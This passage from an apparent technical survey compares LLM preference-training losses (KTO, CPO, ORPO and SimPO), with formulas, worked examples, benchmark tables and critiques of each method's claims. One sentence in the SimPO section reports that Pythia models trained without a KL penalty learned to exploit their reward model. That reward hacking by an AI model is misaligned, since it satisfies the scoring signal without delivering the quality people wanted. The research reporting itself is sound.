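To test whether being a HALO matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models at 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models at 7, 13 and 30 billion. The data combined three public collections, Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the responses used as SFT targets. The two HALOs, DPO and an offline version of PPO, did at least as well as SLiC and conditional SFT at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters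 up. Because the four losses differ in many ways, the comparison can't establish that the human-like shape made the difference. A more useful result was that offline PPO matched DPO on every model except the largest Llama, although its only rewards were +1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones, which suggested that a good-or-bad label might be enough.

### The KTO loss

For a response y to a prompt x, let r_θ(x, y) = log( π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ), which is DPO's implicit reward without the factor β. The KTO loss is

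L_KTO = E[ λ_y − v(x, y) ]

v(x, y) = λ_D σ( β( r_θ(x, y) − z_0 ) ) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ( β( z_0 − r_θ(x, y) ) ) if y is undesirable

The weight λ_D applies to desirable responses and λ_U to undesirable ones. The term λ_y, which equals the weight for the response's class, only keeps the loss from going negative. The sigmoid σ replaces the human value function, whose exponent makes optimization difficult. The loss is low for a desirable response when its log-ratio is well above the reference point z_0, and for an undesirable response when its log-ratio is well below z_0.

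KTO's reference point, z_0, takes the place of the rejected response in DPO. In principle, it is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, a choice that follows from the algebra behind DPO. DPO removes the term β log Z(x) by subtracting the reward of another response to the same prompt. Subtracting the average reward of the policy's own responses to that prompt also removes it, and the average log-ratio over those responses is the KL divergence.

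KTO treats the invented pair from the first section as two separate examples, with log-ratios of 2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. Suppose β = 0.1, z_0 = 0.5 and both weights are 1. The chosen response is 1.5 above the reference point z_0, so its value is σ(0.15) = 0.537 and its loss is 0.463. The rejected response is 1.5 below z_0, which is the correct side for a rejected response, so its loss is also 0.463. Before training, when both log-ratios and z_0 were 0, each loss was 0.5.

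KTO is a pointwise objective, which means it pushes each response up or down separately. NCA and APO, two other losses from 2024, do the same. In theory, this lets KTO distinguish policies that DPO treats as equal. The policy from the first section that made both responses less likely had log-ratios of −1 and −4. With z_0 unchanged, its KTO losses are 0.537 and 0.389. They sum to 0.927, barely more than the better policy's 0.925, because the sigmoid is almost straight over this short range. If both of the better policy's log-ratios were 30 lower, the sum would be 0.986, while DPO's loss would still be 0.554. KTO therefore penalizes a policy that makes good responses less likely, but only weakly until the shift is large.

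### Estimating the reference point

Computing the KL divergence properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current batch, pairing each with another example's prompt. With m examples, it forms the pairs (x_1, y_2), (x_2, y_3) through (x_m, y_1), averages their log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 1.5, −0.5, 2 and −1, then z_0 is 0.5 for all four examples. The estimate requires one more forward pass and at least two examples per batch.

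Correctly matched responses would be a poor choice for this estimate because people often selected them as especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large rewards. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that the mismatched estimate is biased too. They add that human reference points are also biased, toward whatever a person has judged recently, but this analogy doesn't show that the two biases are alike. Because the estimate uses responses from the dataset, KTO, like DPO and IPO, has no penalty on what the policy generates.

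KTO doesn't pass gradients through the reference point z_0, so z_0 affects only how hard the loss pushes each desirable response up and each undesirable one down. The paper's intuition is that if the policy bluntly raises the reward of desirable responses, the KL term rises too and the value does not improve. Its claim that this "forces the model to learn exactly what makes an output desirable" is too strong, because every desirable response still gets an upward push. If SFT on the desirable responses comes first, the estimate of z_0 soon approaches zero, and the authors say that one can then skip it.

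### What the class weights do

Both weights default to 1. When one class is larger, the paper recommends choosing them so that λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) lies between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, λ_U can stay at 1 and λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

The weights therefore mainly correct for imbalance. After that correction, the recommended range favors desirable examples, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that good answers raise scores on most benchmarks more than bad ones lower them, and that preventing toxic output might require giving more weight to undesirable examples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that in KTO a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, yet it gives both a default weight of 1.0.

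### KTO against DPO

The main comparison used the same seven models and data as the test of HALOs, with each preference pair split into one desirable and one undesirable example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at all sizes. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. All methods used DPO's default learning rate. The authors recommend a learning rate for KTO that is 2 to 10 times the best rate for DPO, so using DPO's default is unlikely to have favored KTO.

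A second experiment trained the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The benchmarks included GSM8K (school math problems), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks), TydiQA (questions in many languages) and AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
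| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z_0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, log σ as value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, identity as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is probably real, but the four points lost by fixing z_0 at zero could be due to chance. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions and a standard error of about 3.5 points per score. KTO did worse than DPO on TydiQA.

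In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B on ever smaller shares of the desirable examples while keeping all the undesirable ones. With 90% of the desirable examples removed and λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full pairs. Most of the remaining examples no longer had a partner, so KTO can't have depended on having both halves of a comparison.

They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, where the two responses to a prompt were written independently. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT targets 60.0% of the time. The figure was 65.2% for KTO trained on all responses and 63.1% for KTO trained on one response per prompt, which used 72% less data. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either way, so these results don't show which method is better. Human ratings showed a clearer difference. Over 214 comparisons for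 each model, raters preferred KTO's answers to the targets 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%.

All of these labels still came from preference datasets. The authors call it "naive" to label the losing response undesirable, since the loser of a close comparison may be a good answer. None of these experiments used real thumbs-up clicks or sales records, the kinds of data KTO was designed for.

On the larger Llama models, with 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO. This was not true of any other method tested. DPO without SFT produced much longer answers that rambled and included entire invented conversations. KTO probably works without SFT because it contains something close to SFT. It always raises the probability of a desirable response, whereas DPO's loss can fall while the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses decline. Training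 with KTO on desirable responses only, with a small β, gave results similar to those of SFT.

### Why a single label might be enough

The paper offers two explanations for why a weaker signal didn't produce weaker models. One is that KTO ignores some of the noise in human feedback. The gradient for each response has the weight

λ_y β σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), with z = r_θ(x, y) − z_0

This weight is largest at the reference point and approaches zero in both directions. In the example pair it is 0.25β for each response, but for a desirable response whose log-ratio is 50 below the reference point, it is only 0.007β. DPO instead gives a badly ranked pair a large weight, 0.99β at a margin of −5. KTO's near-zero weight is useful if the response is mislabeled, but if the label is correct and the example is merely difficult, KTO fails to learn from it. The authors suggest a lower β and more epochs in that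 case. KTO does not protect against wrong labels at the start of training, when every log-ratio is zero and a wrong label counts as much as a correct one.

The results in the table support this explanation. Replacing σ with log σ in the value function keeps the unpaired labels and the reference point but restores a strong gradient for badly ranked examples. With this change, all four scores are within 2.5 points of DPO's. KTO's advantage on this dataset seems to come from the bounded loss rather than from judging responses one at a time.

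A related theorem concerns contradictory preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer the 40-token response in the example pair and 20% prefer the 20-token one. The shorter response is e^28, or roughly 1.4 × 10^12, times as likely as the longer one under the reference model. DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the reference odds in favor of the longer response by only (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million, so the trained policy still gives the minority's choice more probability. With equal class weights, a KTO update always moves the odds toward the majority's choice.

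Whether this is an advantage depends on the goal. DPO's solution is the optimum of the RLHF objective for these preferences and this reference model. The proof for KTO shows that, as long as z_0 stays fixed, the loss keeps falling as the majority response becomes more likely relative to the minority one, whatever the current odds. Even a 51% majority would eventually drive the minority response's probability to zero. DPO does this only when preferences are unanimous, so KTO's exact minimum is more extreme than that of DPO, the loss IPO was meant to repair. In practice, shrinking gradients and short training prevent this collapse. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

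The other explanation is that a policy can fit preferences well without giving people much value in the sense of prospect theory. Adding the same constant to all rewards for a prompt doesn't affect DPO, but it changes the values if the reference point stays fixed. That condition is hard to justify here, because KTO's derivation defines the reference point as an average reward, which would rise by the same constant and leave the values unchanged.

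### How much the psychology contributes

KTO's loss retains little of the fitted human value function. The sigmoid keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity on both sides of it, but sensitivity falls much faster. With α = 0.88, the human curve is only 24% less steep at ten times the distance from the reference point. KTO's curve at β = 0.1 is 97% less steep at a distance of 50 than at 5. In this respect the human curve is closer to the identity function, which ruined the model's performance on BIG-Bench Hard.

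Human-like loss aversion didn't help either. With λ_U = 1 and λ_D = 0.5, undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the human ratio of 2.25. Scores fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K, although coding improved slightly.

One can also reach nearly the same loss without any psychology. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), published two months after the KTO paper, treats the policy as a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down responses. Its loss, BCO, is

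L_BCO = E[ −log σ( βr_θ(x, y_w) − δ ) ] + E[ −log σ( δ − βr_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

For any δ, the sum of the two terms on a pair is an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards. With unpaired data, BCO sets δ to a moving average of the midpoint between the mean rewards of the two classes. In the example pair, the implicit rewards 0.2 and −0.1 give δ = 0.05, which equals KTO's reference point of 0.5 times β. Each term is 0.621, and their sum of 1.242 is above the DPO loss of 0.554. Here BCO differs from KTO only in using −log σ where KTO uses 1 − σ. Prospect theory may have led Ethayarajh and colleagues to KTO's bounded loss, but saturation explains the benefits of that loss just as well as prospect theory does.

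### Later work on unpaired labels

Two of the KTO authors later added the part of prospect theory that KTO had left out, a weighting function under which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) assumes that people misjudge a model's output in the same way as monetary gambles. Its method modifies an existing loss by replacing the reference model with a copy of the recent policy every few steps and clipping each token's probability ratio at asymmetric limits.

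With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on fresh samples from the policy gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, whether the loss was DPO, KTO or GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO). The modified losses closed this gap using the same offline data. Liu and colleagues caution that this works only when the data are already fairly likely under the starting model. Clipping and a moving reference model were already standard in reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't establish the psychological explanation. The result means that the source of the responses can matter a great deal for KTO, even if the labels are equally cheap to collect.

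Other researchers have applied the unpaired format to new kinds of models and data. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) used it for image generators, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) used it for diffusion language models. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the KTO loss for code, where binary labels are natural because a program either passes its tests or fails. KTO is better suited to such settings than to those where pairs already exist, since later controlled comparisons found that pointwise losses perform worse than pairwise ones.

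KTO's reference point remains a weakness. Its estimate depends on the other examples in the batch, so the same response with the same label can get a different loss from one step to the next. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which treats KTO and BCO as closely related, modifies the objective partly to reduce the bias from computing this point from a batch.

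## January to March 2024: CPO and ORPO drop the reference model

Like DPO, IPO and KTO compare the policy with a frozen copy of the starting model. Two new methods removed that copy. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), published in January 2024, was developed for machine translation. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), published in March, also merged supervised fine-tuning and preference training into a single run.

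### What the reference model costs

A reference model adds a second set of weights in memory and a second forward pass (the computation that gives a text its probability) for each response. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) introduced CPO in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* and wrote that using a reference model doubles both memory and processing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still makes the claim about memory.

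Both figures are too high for ordinary training, in which all the weights change. Training also requires a backward pass to compute gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass over one response takes 1 unit of computation, the policy uses 6 units per pair and the reference model 2, so dropping the reference model saves a quarter. The memory saving is even smaller, because the policy also stores a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each weight, while the frozen reference model stores only its weights. This estimate fits the modest savings that Meng and colleagues measured. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) lists peak memory per GPU as 77 GB for DPO and 69 GB for SimPO, which has no reference model.

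The reference model's share of memory is larger when training changes only a few weights. Xu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the 13 billion original parameters and trains 12 million added ones. A full second copy of the model could then nearly double the memory. But the frozen weights are the same in both models, so a program could store them once and keep two versions of only the 12 million added parameters.

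### Translations that are good but not perfect

Xu and colleagues wanted to improve ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. They found flaws in many of the human translations used for its SFT. On FLORES-200, a well-regarded dataset, an automatic quality model rated ALMA's English translation above the human one 73% of the time. SFT also includes no examples of translations to avoid.

The team therefore collected three translations of each sentence, from a human, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three without using the human version as the standard. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. This gave about 20,000 pairs, covering translation in both directions between English and five other languages. Many of the rejected translations were good ones with a small flaw, and these worked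 better than artificial errors. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the chosen translations that had words deleted or swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13.

### The CPO loss

CPO trains on these pairs with the loss

L_CPO = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x) ) ] − E[ log π_θ(y_w | x) ]

The first part, the preference term, is DPO with a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability, so the two reference log-probabilities cancel. Using a uniform reference also removes the pull toward the starting model. In the RLHF objective, a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution would reward the policy for spreading its probability over all possible texts, most of which are gibberish.

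Xu and colleagues justify the approximation with a theorem. Suppose DPO's reference model were an ideal policy π_w that gives each chosen response a probability of 1. Write a for π_θ(y_w)^β, b for π_θ(y_l)^β and c for π_w(y_l)^β. The DPO loss for a pair becomes

−log( ac/(ac + b) ) = log( (ac + b)/a ) − log c

Because c is at most 1, the first term on the right is at most log((a + b)/a), which is CPO's preference term. The other term, −log c, doesn't depend on the policy. So minimizing CPO's preference term minimizes an upper bound on this DPO loss, up to a constant.

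The bound is weak support for CPO, and the case for the method has to rest on its experiments. In practice, DPO's reference model is the starting model, so the bound applies to a loss that nobody trains with. A policy that gives the chosen response a probability of 1 must also give the rejected one a probability of 0, which makes c zero and the constant infinite.

The second part of the loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. Xu and colleagues derive it from a constraint that the policy stay close to π_w, and call it a behavior cloning regularizer. It has a lot of influence because, in the formula, its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of 1, while the preference term's weight can't exceed β, which was 0.1 in their experiments.

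On the invented pair from the first section, the log-probabilities are −48 for the chosen response and −23 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is −2.5 and CPO's preference term is 2.58, against a DPO loss of 0.554. The two responses are almost equally likely per token, but the chosen one has twice as many tokens and so a much lower sum. If the shorter response were the chosen one, the term would be 0.08. The gradient weights are 0.92β and 0.08β respectively, so CPO weights the pair much more heavily when the chosen response is the longer one. This matters little in translation, where two versions of a sentence have similar lengths. It may matter more in chat, where Meng and colleagues found that CPO's responses were 50% longer on average than SimPO's.

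### What improved the translations

The tests used sentences from the WMT translation competitions of 2021 and 2022. The scores below are averages over five languages.

| Training | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
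| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

CPO raised ALMA above GPT-4 and the competition winners for translation from English, and almost to GPT-4's level for translation into English. DPO on the same data made ALMA slightly worse. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO comes from the likelihood term. Adding that term to DPO closes 2.67 points of the 3.67-point KIWI-XXL gap for translation from English, and nearly the whole gap for translation into English. The uniform reference model did no harm here, and may have helped a little for translation from English.

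Xu and colleagues had also used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET to select the training data, so a model could have learned to score well on them without translating better. They therefore checked BLEURT, an unrelated metric, and scores rose by about a point. Four bilingual raters also compared 400 translations from Chinese into English. They preferred the CPO model's version 37.5% of the time and the original ALMA's 22.2%, and the rest were ties. BLEU, which counts words shared with a human translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English, but the researchers consider BLEU outdated for strong models. The human ratings are the best evidence that the improvement is real, although they cover only one direction.

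### SFT raises the rejected responses too

ORPO starts from a problem with SFT that Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) describe. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones. SFT teaches the model what dialogue looks like, which makes both responses more likely, and its loss has no term that penalizes the rejected one.

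Unlikelihood training, an older technique, penalizes unwanted tokens, such as recent words that a model might repeat. Hong and colleagues wanted a similar penalty for entire rejected responses. They argued that adding it to the SFT loss would make both a separate preference stage and a reference model unnecessary. As *RainbowPO* (2024) points out, ORPO resembles CPO but also normalizes for length and replaces probabilities with odds.

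### The ORPO loss and its gradient

Let P(y | x) be the response's probability after length normalization, so that log P is log π_θ(y | x) divided by the number of tokens. The odds of a response are

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / ( 1 − P(y | x) )

and the odds ratio is odds(y_w | x) divided by odds(y_l | x). The loss is

L_ORPO = E[ −log P(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w | x)/odds(y_l | x) ) ) ]

The first term is SFT on the chosen response, and λ sets the strength of the odds-ratio term.

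In the example pair, the average log-probabilities are −1.2 and −1.15, so P is 0.301 for the chosen response and 0.317 for the rejected one. The odds are 0.431 and 0.463, their ratio is 0.930, and the odds term is 0.730. With λ = 0.1, the whole loss is 1.2 + 0.073 = 1.273. Doubling the length of the chosen response no longer changes the loss, as long as its average log-probability stays the same.

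Hong and colleagues explain that odds of k mean the model is k times as likely to generate the response as not to. Because P is a geometric mean over tokens, this is not literally true. The model's actual probability of generating the chosen response is e^−48, or about 10^−21. Odds and probability are almost equal when the probability is that small, so without length normalization an odds ratio would be almost the same as a probability ratio.

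The gradient of the odds term is −δ · h, where

δ = 1 / ( 1 + odds(y_w | x)/odds(y_l | x) )

h = ∇log P(y_w | x)/( 1 − P(y_w | x) ) − ∇log P(y_l | x)/( 1 − P(y_l | x) )

The ORPO paper omits the minus sign. The factor δ works like the weight in DPO. It is near 1 when the rejected response has much higher odds than the chosen one, and near 0 when the chosen one has much higher odds. The factors 1/(1 − P) grow with probability, from 1.4 at P = 0.3 to 10 at P = 0.9, although one sentence in the paper says the opposite. Together, these factors lower the probability of a rejected response most strongly when the model is very likely to produce it.

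In the example, δ is 0.52. With λ = 0.1, the odds term raises the average log-probability of the chosen response with a weight of 0.074 and lowers that of the rejected response with a weight of 0.076. The SFT term raises the chosen response with a weight of 1, so at this setting ORPO is mostly SFT.

Experiments with Mistral-7B at three values of λ support this. At λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely, but the rejected ones did not become less likely. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 1.0, both became less likely while the gap between them widened. The paper's best models used 0.1, even though the penalty was meant to make rejected responses less likely and was too weak to do so at that value. Raising λ to 1.0 lowered MT-Bench scores in math, reasoning and extraction but raised them in roleplay, humanities and STEM.

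### Why odds instead of probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio over a simpler ratio of probabilities because, they argue, the probability ratio forces the two responses too far apart. They drew 50,000 pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratio covers a wider range than the log probability ratio. A loss based on odds can therefore reach a low value with a more moderate difference between the responses. If P is 0.5 for the chosen response and the margin has to reach 2, P for the rejected response must fall to 0.12 under the odds ratio and to 0.07 under the probability ratio. If the log probability ratio is multiplied by β = 0.2, as in one of the cases they plotted, it must fall to about 0.00002. They worry that such strong suppression during SFT, while the model is still learning the domain, could make its output degenerate.

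In a training run with the probability ratio, the log-probability of rejected responses soon dropped below −4. With the odds ratio and the same hyperparameters, this happened only after the model began to overfit. The comparison supports the claim about suppression, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Most of the contrast in the numerical example comes from β rather than the odds. When P is 0.3 for the chosen response, closer to the example pair, the rejected response has to fall to 0.055 with odds and not much lower, to 0.041, with an unscaled probability ratio.

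### ORPO's benchmark results

The main experiments trained Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters, λ = 0.25), Llama-2 (7 billion, λ = 0.2) and Mistral (7 billion, λ = 0.1) on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α used the standard version of the dataset and Mistral-ORPO-β a cleaned one. AlpacaEval 1 compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates without length control.

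| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr β (Mistral, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-ORPO-α | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-ORPO-β | 91.4% | 12.2% |

On MT-Bench, the two Mistral models scored 7.23 and 7.32. These are good results for models trained on one public dataset, but they don't show that ORPO is better than DPO. The lead over Zephyr β on AlpacaEval 2 could be due to chance, since the standard error is about one point for each Mistral model. Zephyr was also trained on different data.

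The controlled comparisons have a weak DPO baseline. Llama-2 gave outputs that could not be evaluated after SFT and DPO, which the ORPO paper counts in ORPO's favor. Poor tuning may explain the failure, since the DPO learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the highest that Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried for preference training in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

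A reward model judged the outputs of the smaller OPT models. ORPO's win rate against DPO on the Anthropic data was 41.7% at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback it rose from 48.8% to 57.8% over the same range. Hong and colleagues see a trend in favor of ORPO as models grow, but the trend is based on only three small models. Phi-2 and Llama-2 models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than those trained with DPO, and more varied answers to different prompts.

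### Whether one stage is an advantage

Hong and colleagues claim that ORPO uses less memory than DPO and halves the number of forward passes, from four to two for each pair. They base this on the structure of the two methods, not on measured run times. By the count used earlier, an epoch of SFT on the chosen responses takes 3 units per pair, an epoch of DPO takes 8, and an epoch of ORPO takes 6. If each method needed only one epoch, ORPO would take 6 units against 11 for SFT followed by DPO. However, the appendix lists ten epochs for ORPO, one for SFT and three for DPO, which comes to 60 units against 27. The selected ORPO checkpoint may have come from an earlier epoch, and a figure caption lists a single epoch for the Mistral models, so the saving depends on how long ORPO has to train.

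Merging the stages also seems to lower quality. Meng and colleagues got better results when they started ORPO from an SFT model instead of a base model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a clear improvement when they ran SFT first and then trained with only the odds term. They suspected the SFT term was redundant because the odds term, when expanded, already contains −log P(y_w | x), although another part of the expression partly offsets it.

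The learning rate may be another reason. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best rate for ORPO from a base model was more than ten times the best rate for the odds term after SFT, but a single run has to use the same rate for both tasks. A single run also limits SFT to the chosen responses in the preference data, whereas a separate SFT stage can use any good examples.

The two-stage version of ORPO also has no reference model, and it performed about as well as DPO, so none of this is evidence against dropping the reference model.

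## May 2024: SimPO and the average log-probability

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), published in May 2024, drops the reference model, as CPO and ORPO had done. It also has no SFT term. It scores a response by the average log-probability of its tokens. Meng and colleagues tested it against eight other losses and tuned each of those too, because they suspected that earlier papers had compared new methods with poorly tuned baselines.

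### Reward ranking and likelihood ranking

DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference model, but the trained model uses only its own probabilities when it writes an answer. Meng and colleagues therefore wanted a training score closer to the quantity that guides generation, and they chose the average log-likelihood

(1/|y|) log π_θ(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response.

Average log-likelihood and DPO's implicit reward can rank the same two responses differently. In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen response has the higher implicit reward (0.2 versus −0.1) but the lower average log-likelihood (−1.20 versus −1.15). After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the rejected response had the higher average log-likelihood in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

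Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report a similar result for finished chat models in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. For four open models, ranking accuracy was 53–54% with length normalization and 40–42% without it. It is lower without normalization partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, whose total probability is smaller.

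Chen and colleagues also show why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking. Let c be the log of the reference model's probability ratio, π_ref(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_w | x). The trained model ranks the pair correctly by total probability only once the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the example pair, c is 28, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall from 0.554 to 0.059. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked training pairs had been corrected when the validation loss reached its minimum.

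It is less clear that this mismatch makes answers worse. Llama 2 Chat, one of the four models, was trained with RLHF and ranked responses no better than the two DPO models, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. A model also doesn't maximize the average log-likelihood when it writes. It picks one token at a time and never compares whole responses, and Chen and colleagues point out that no one knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. Meng and colleagues say that decoding "approximately maximizes" the average, but they generated their AlpacaEval 2 answers by random sampling.

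Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate during DPO training. Both rose at first, but once the model had moved far from the reference model, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. A loss that improves the ranking may therefore improve the answers only while the model stays fairly close to the reference model.

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) attributes part of the mismatch to these losses weighting every token equally, even though the first tokens of an answer matter most in generation because all later tokens depend on them. SimPO's average also weights all tokens within a response equally.

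### The SimPO loss

The loss puts the average log-likelihood into the Bradley-Terry formula and subtracts a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ ) ]

SimPO combines parts that had all appeared in earlier methods. RRHF and ORPO compared average log-probabilities, SLiC-HF and IPO had a target for the gap between two responses, and DPO used the logistic link.

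With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the example pair has rewards of −2.4 and −2.3. The gap is −0.1, subtracting the margin gives −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. If the gap exactly equaled the margin, the loss would be 0.693. DPO's loss for the pair is 0.554, which is below 0.693 because the pair is already in the right order by DPO's measure.

DPO also has a margin, but it varies by pair. Its loss compares β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x) with the same difference under the reference model. For the example pair, the reference model's difference is 0.1 × (−50 + 22) = −2.8, so the policy can meet DPO's margin while the chosen response remains far less likely than the rejected one. SimPO requires the same positive margin for every pair, so one can also read it as DPO with a hypothetical reference model.

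Dividing γ by β gives the margin in units of average log-probability. Here it is 0.25, so a typical token of the chosen response should be about 1.3 (e^0.25) times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. The best settings in the paper ranged from 0.12 for one Mistral model to 0.8 for another, or factors of 1.1 and 2.2. The loss keeps falling after the gap passes γ, though more slowly, whereas IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches its target.

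Length normalization also changes how much each token affects training. DPO gives every token in a pair the same weight, so a long response contributes more to the update than a short one. SimPO divides each token's weight by the length of its response, so the two responses count equally overall. In the example, each token in the 20-token rejected response gets twice the weight of a token in the 40-token chosen response.

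The SimPO loss does not ensure that chosen responses become more likely. One policy in the first section lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses to −51 and −26. Its per-token averages are −1.275 and −1.300, so the chosen response's reward is higher by 0.05 and the loss is 0.94. This loss is lower than that of the policy that made the chosen response more likely, because the shorter rejected response lost more log-probability per token. Meng and colleagues observed something similar in training, where raising γ lowered the average log-likelihood of chosen responses.

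### Training without a KL penalty

The case for leaving out a KL penalty is empirical. Meng and colleagues measured the divergence from the starting model on held-out chosen responses and found it "reasonably small", and a larger β reduced it further. With the weaker Mistral starting model, a smaller β gave a better win rate despite more divergence, so they suspect that staying close to a weak model does little good. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they concede that the loss doesn't prevent a model from achieving a low loss while writing badly.

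A derivation came later, from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] + α H( π(y | x) )

From here, the same steps as in DPO's derivation lead to CPO's preference term. Çağatan and Akgün say that length normalization and γ don't follow from the derivation and that they added both by hand. The theory therefore justifies only a version of the loss that lacks SimPO's two distinctive parts, and SimPO performed much worse without length normalization.

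Çağatan and Akgün then trained Pythia models on summaries of Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with the entropy objective and a length-normalized bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three model sizes learned to exploit the reward model, although training with a KL penalty stayed stable at that rate. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT baseline, even at a twentieth of that rate. The smallest model improved at a tenth of the rate, but it improved just as much with the bonus set to zero. Each configuration ran only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed dataset and the target margin restrain SimPO in offline training. If so, its success without a KL penalty would not carry over to training on fresh samples.

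### Nine losses in four setups

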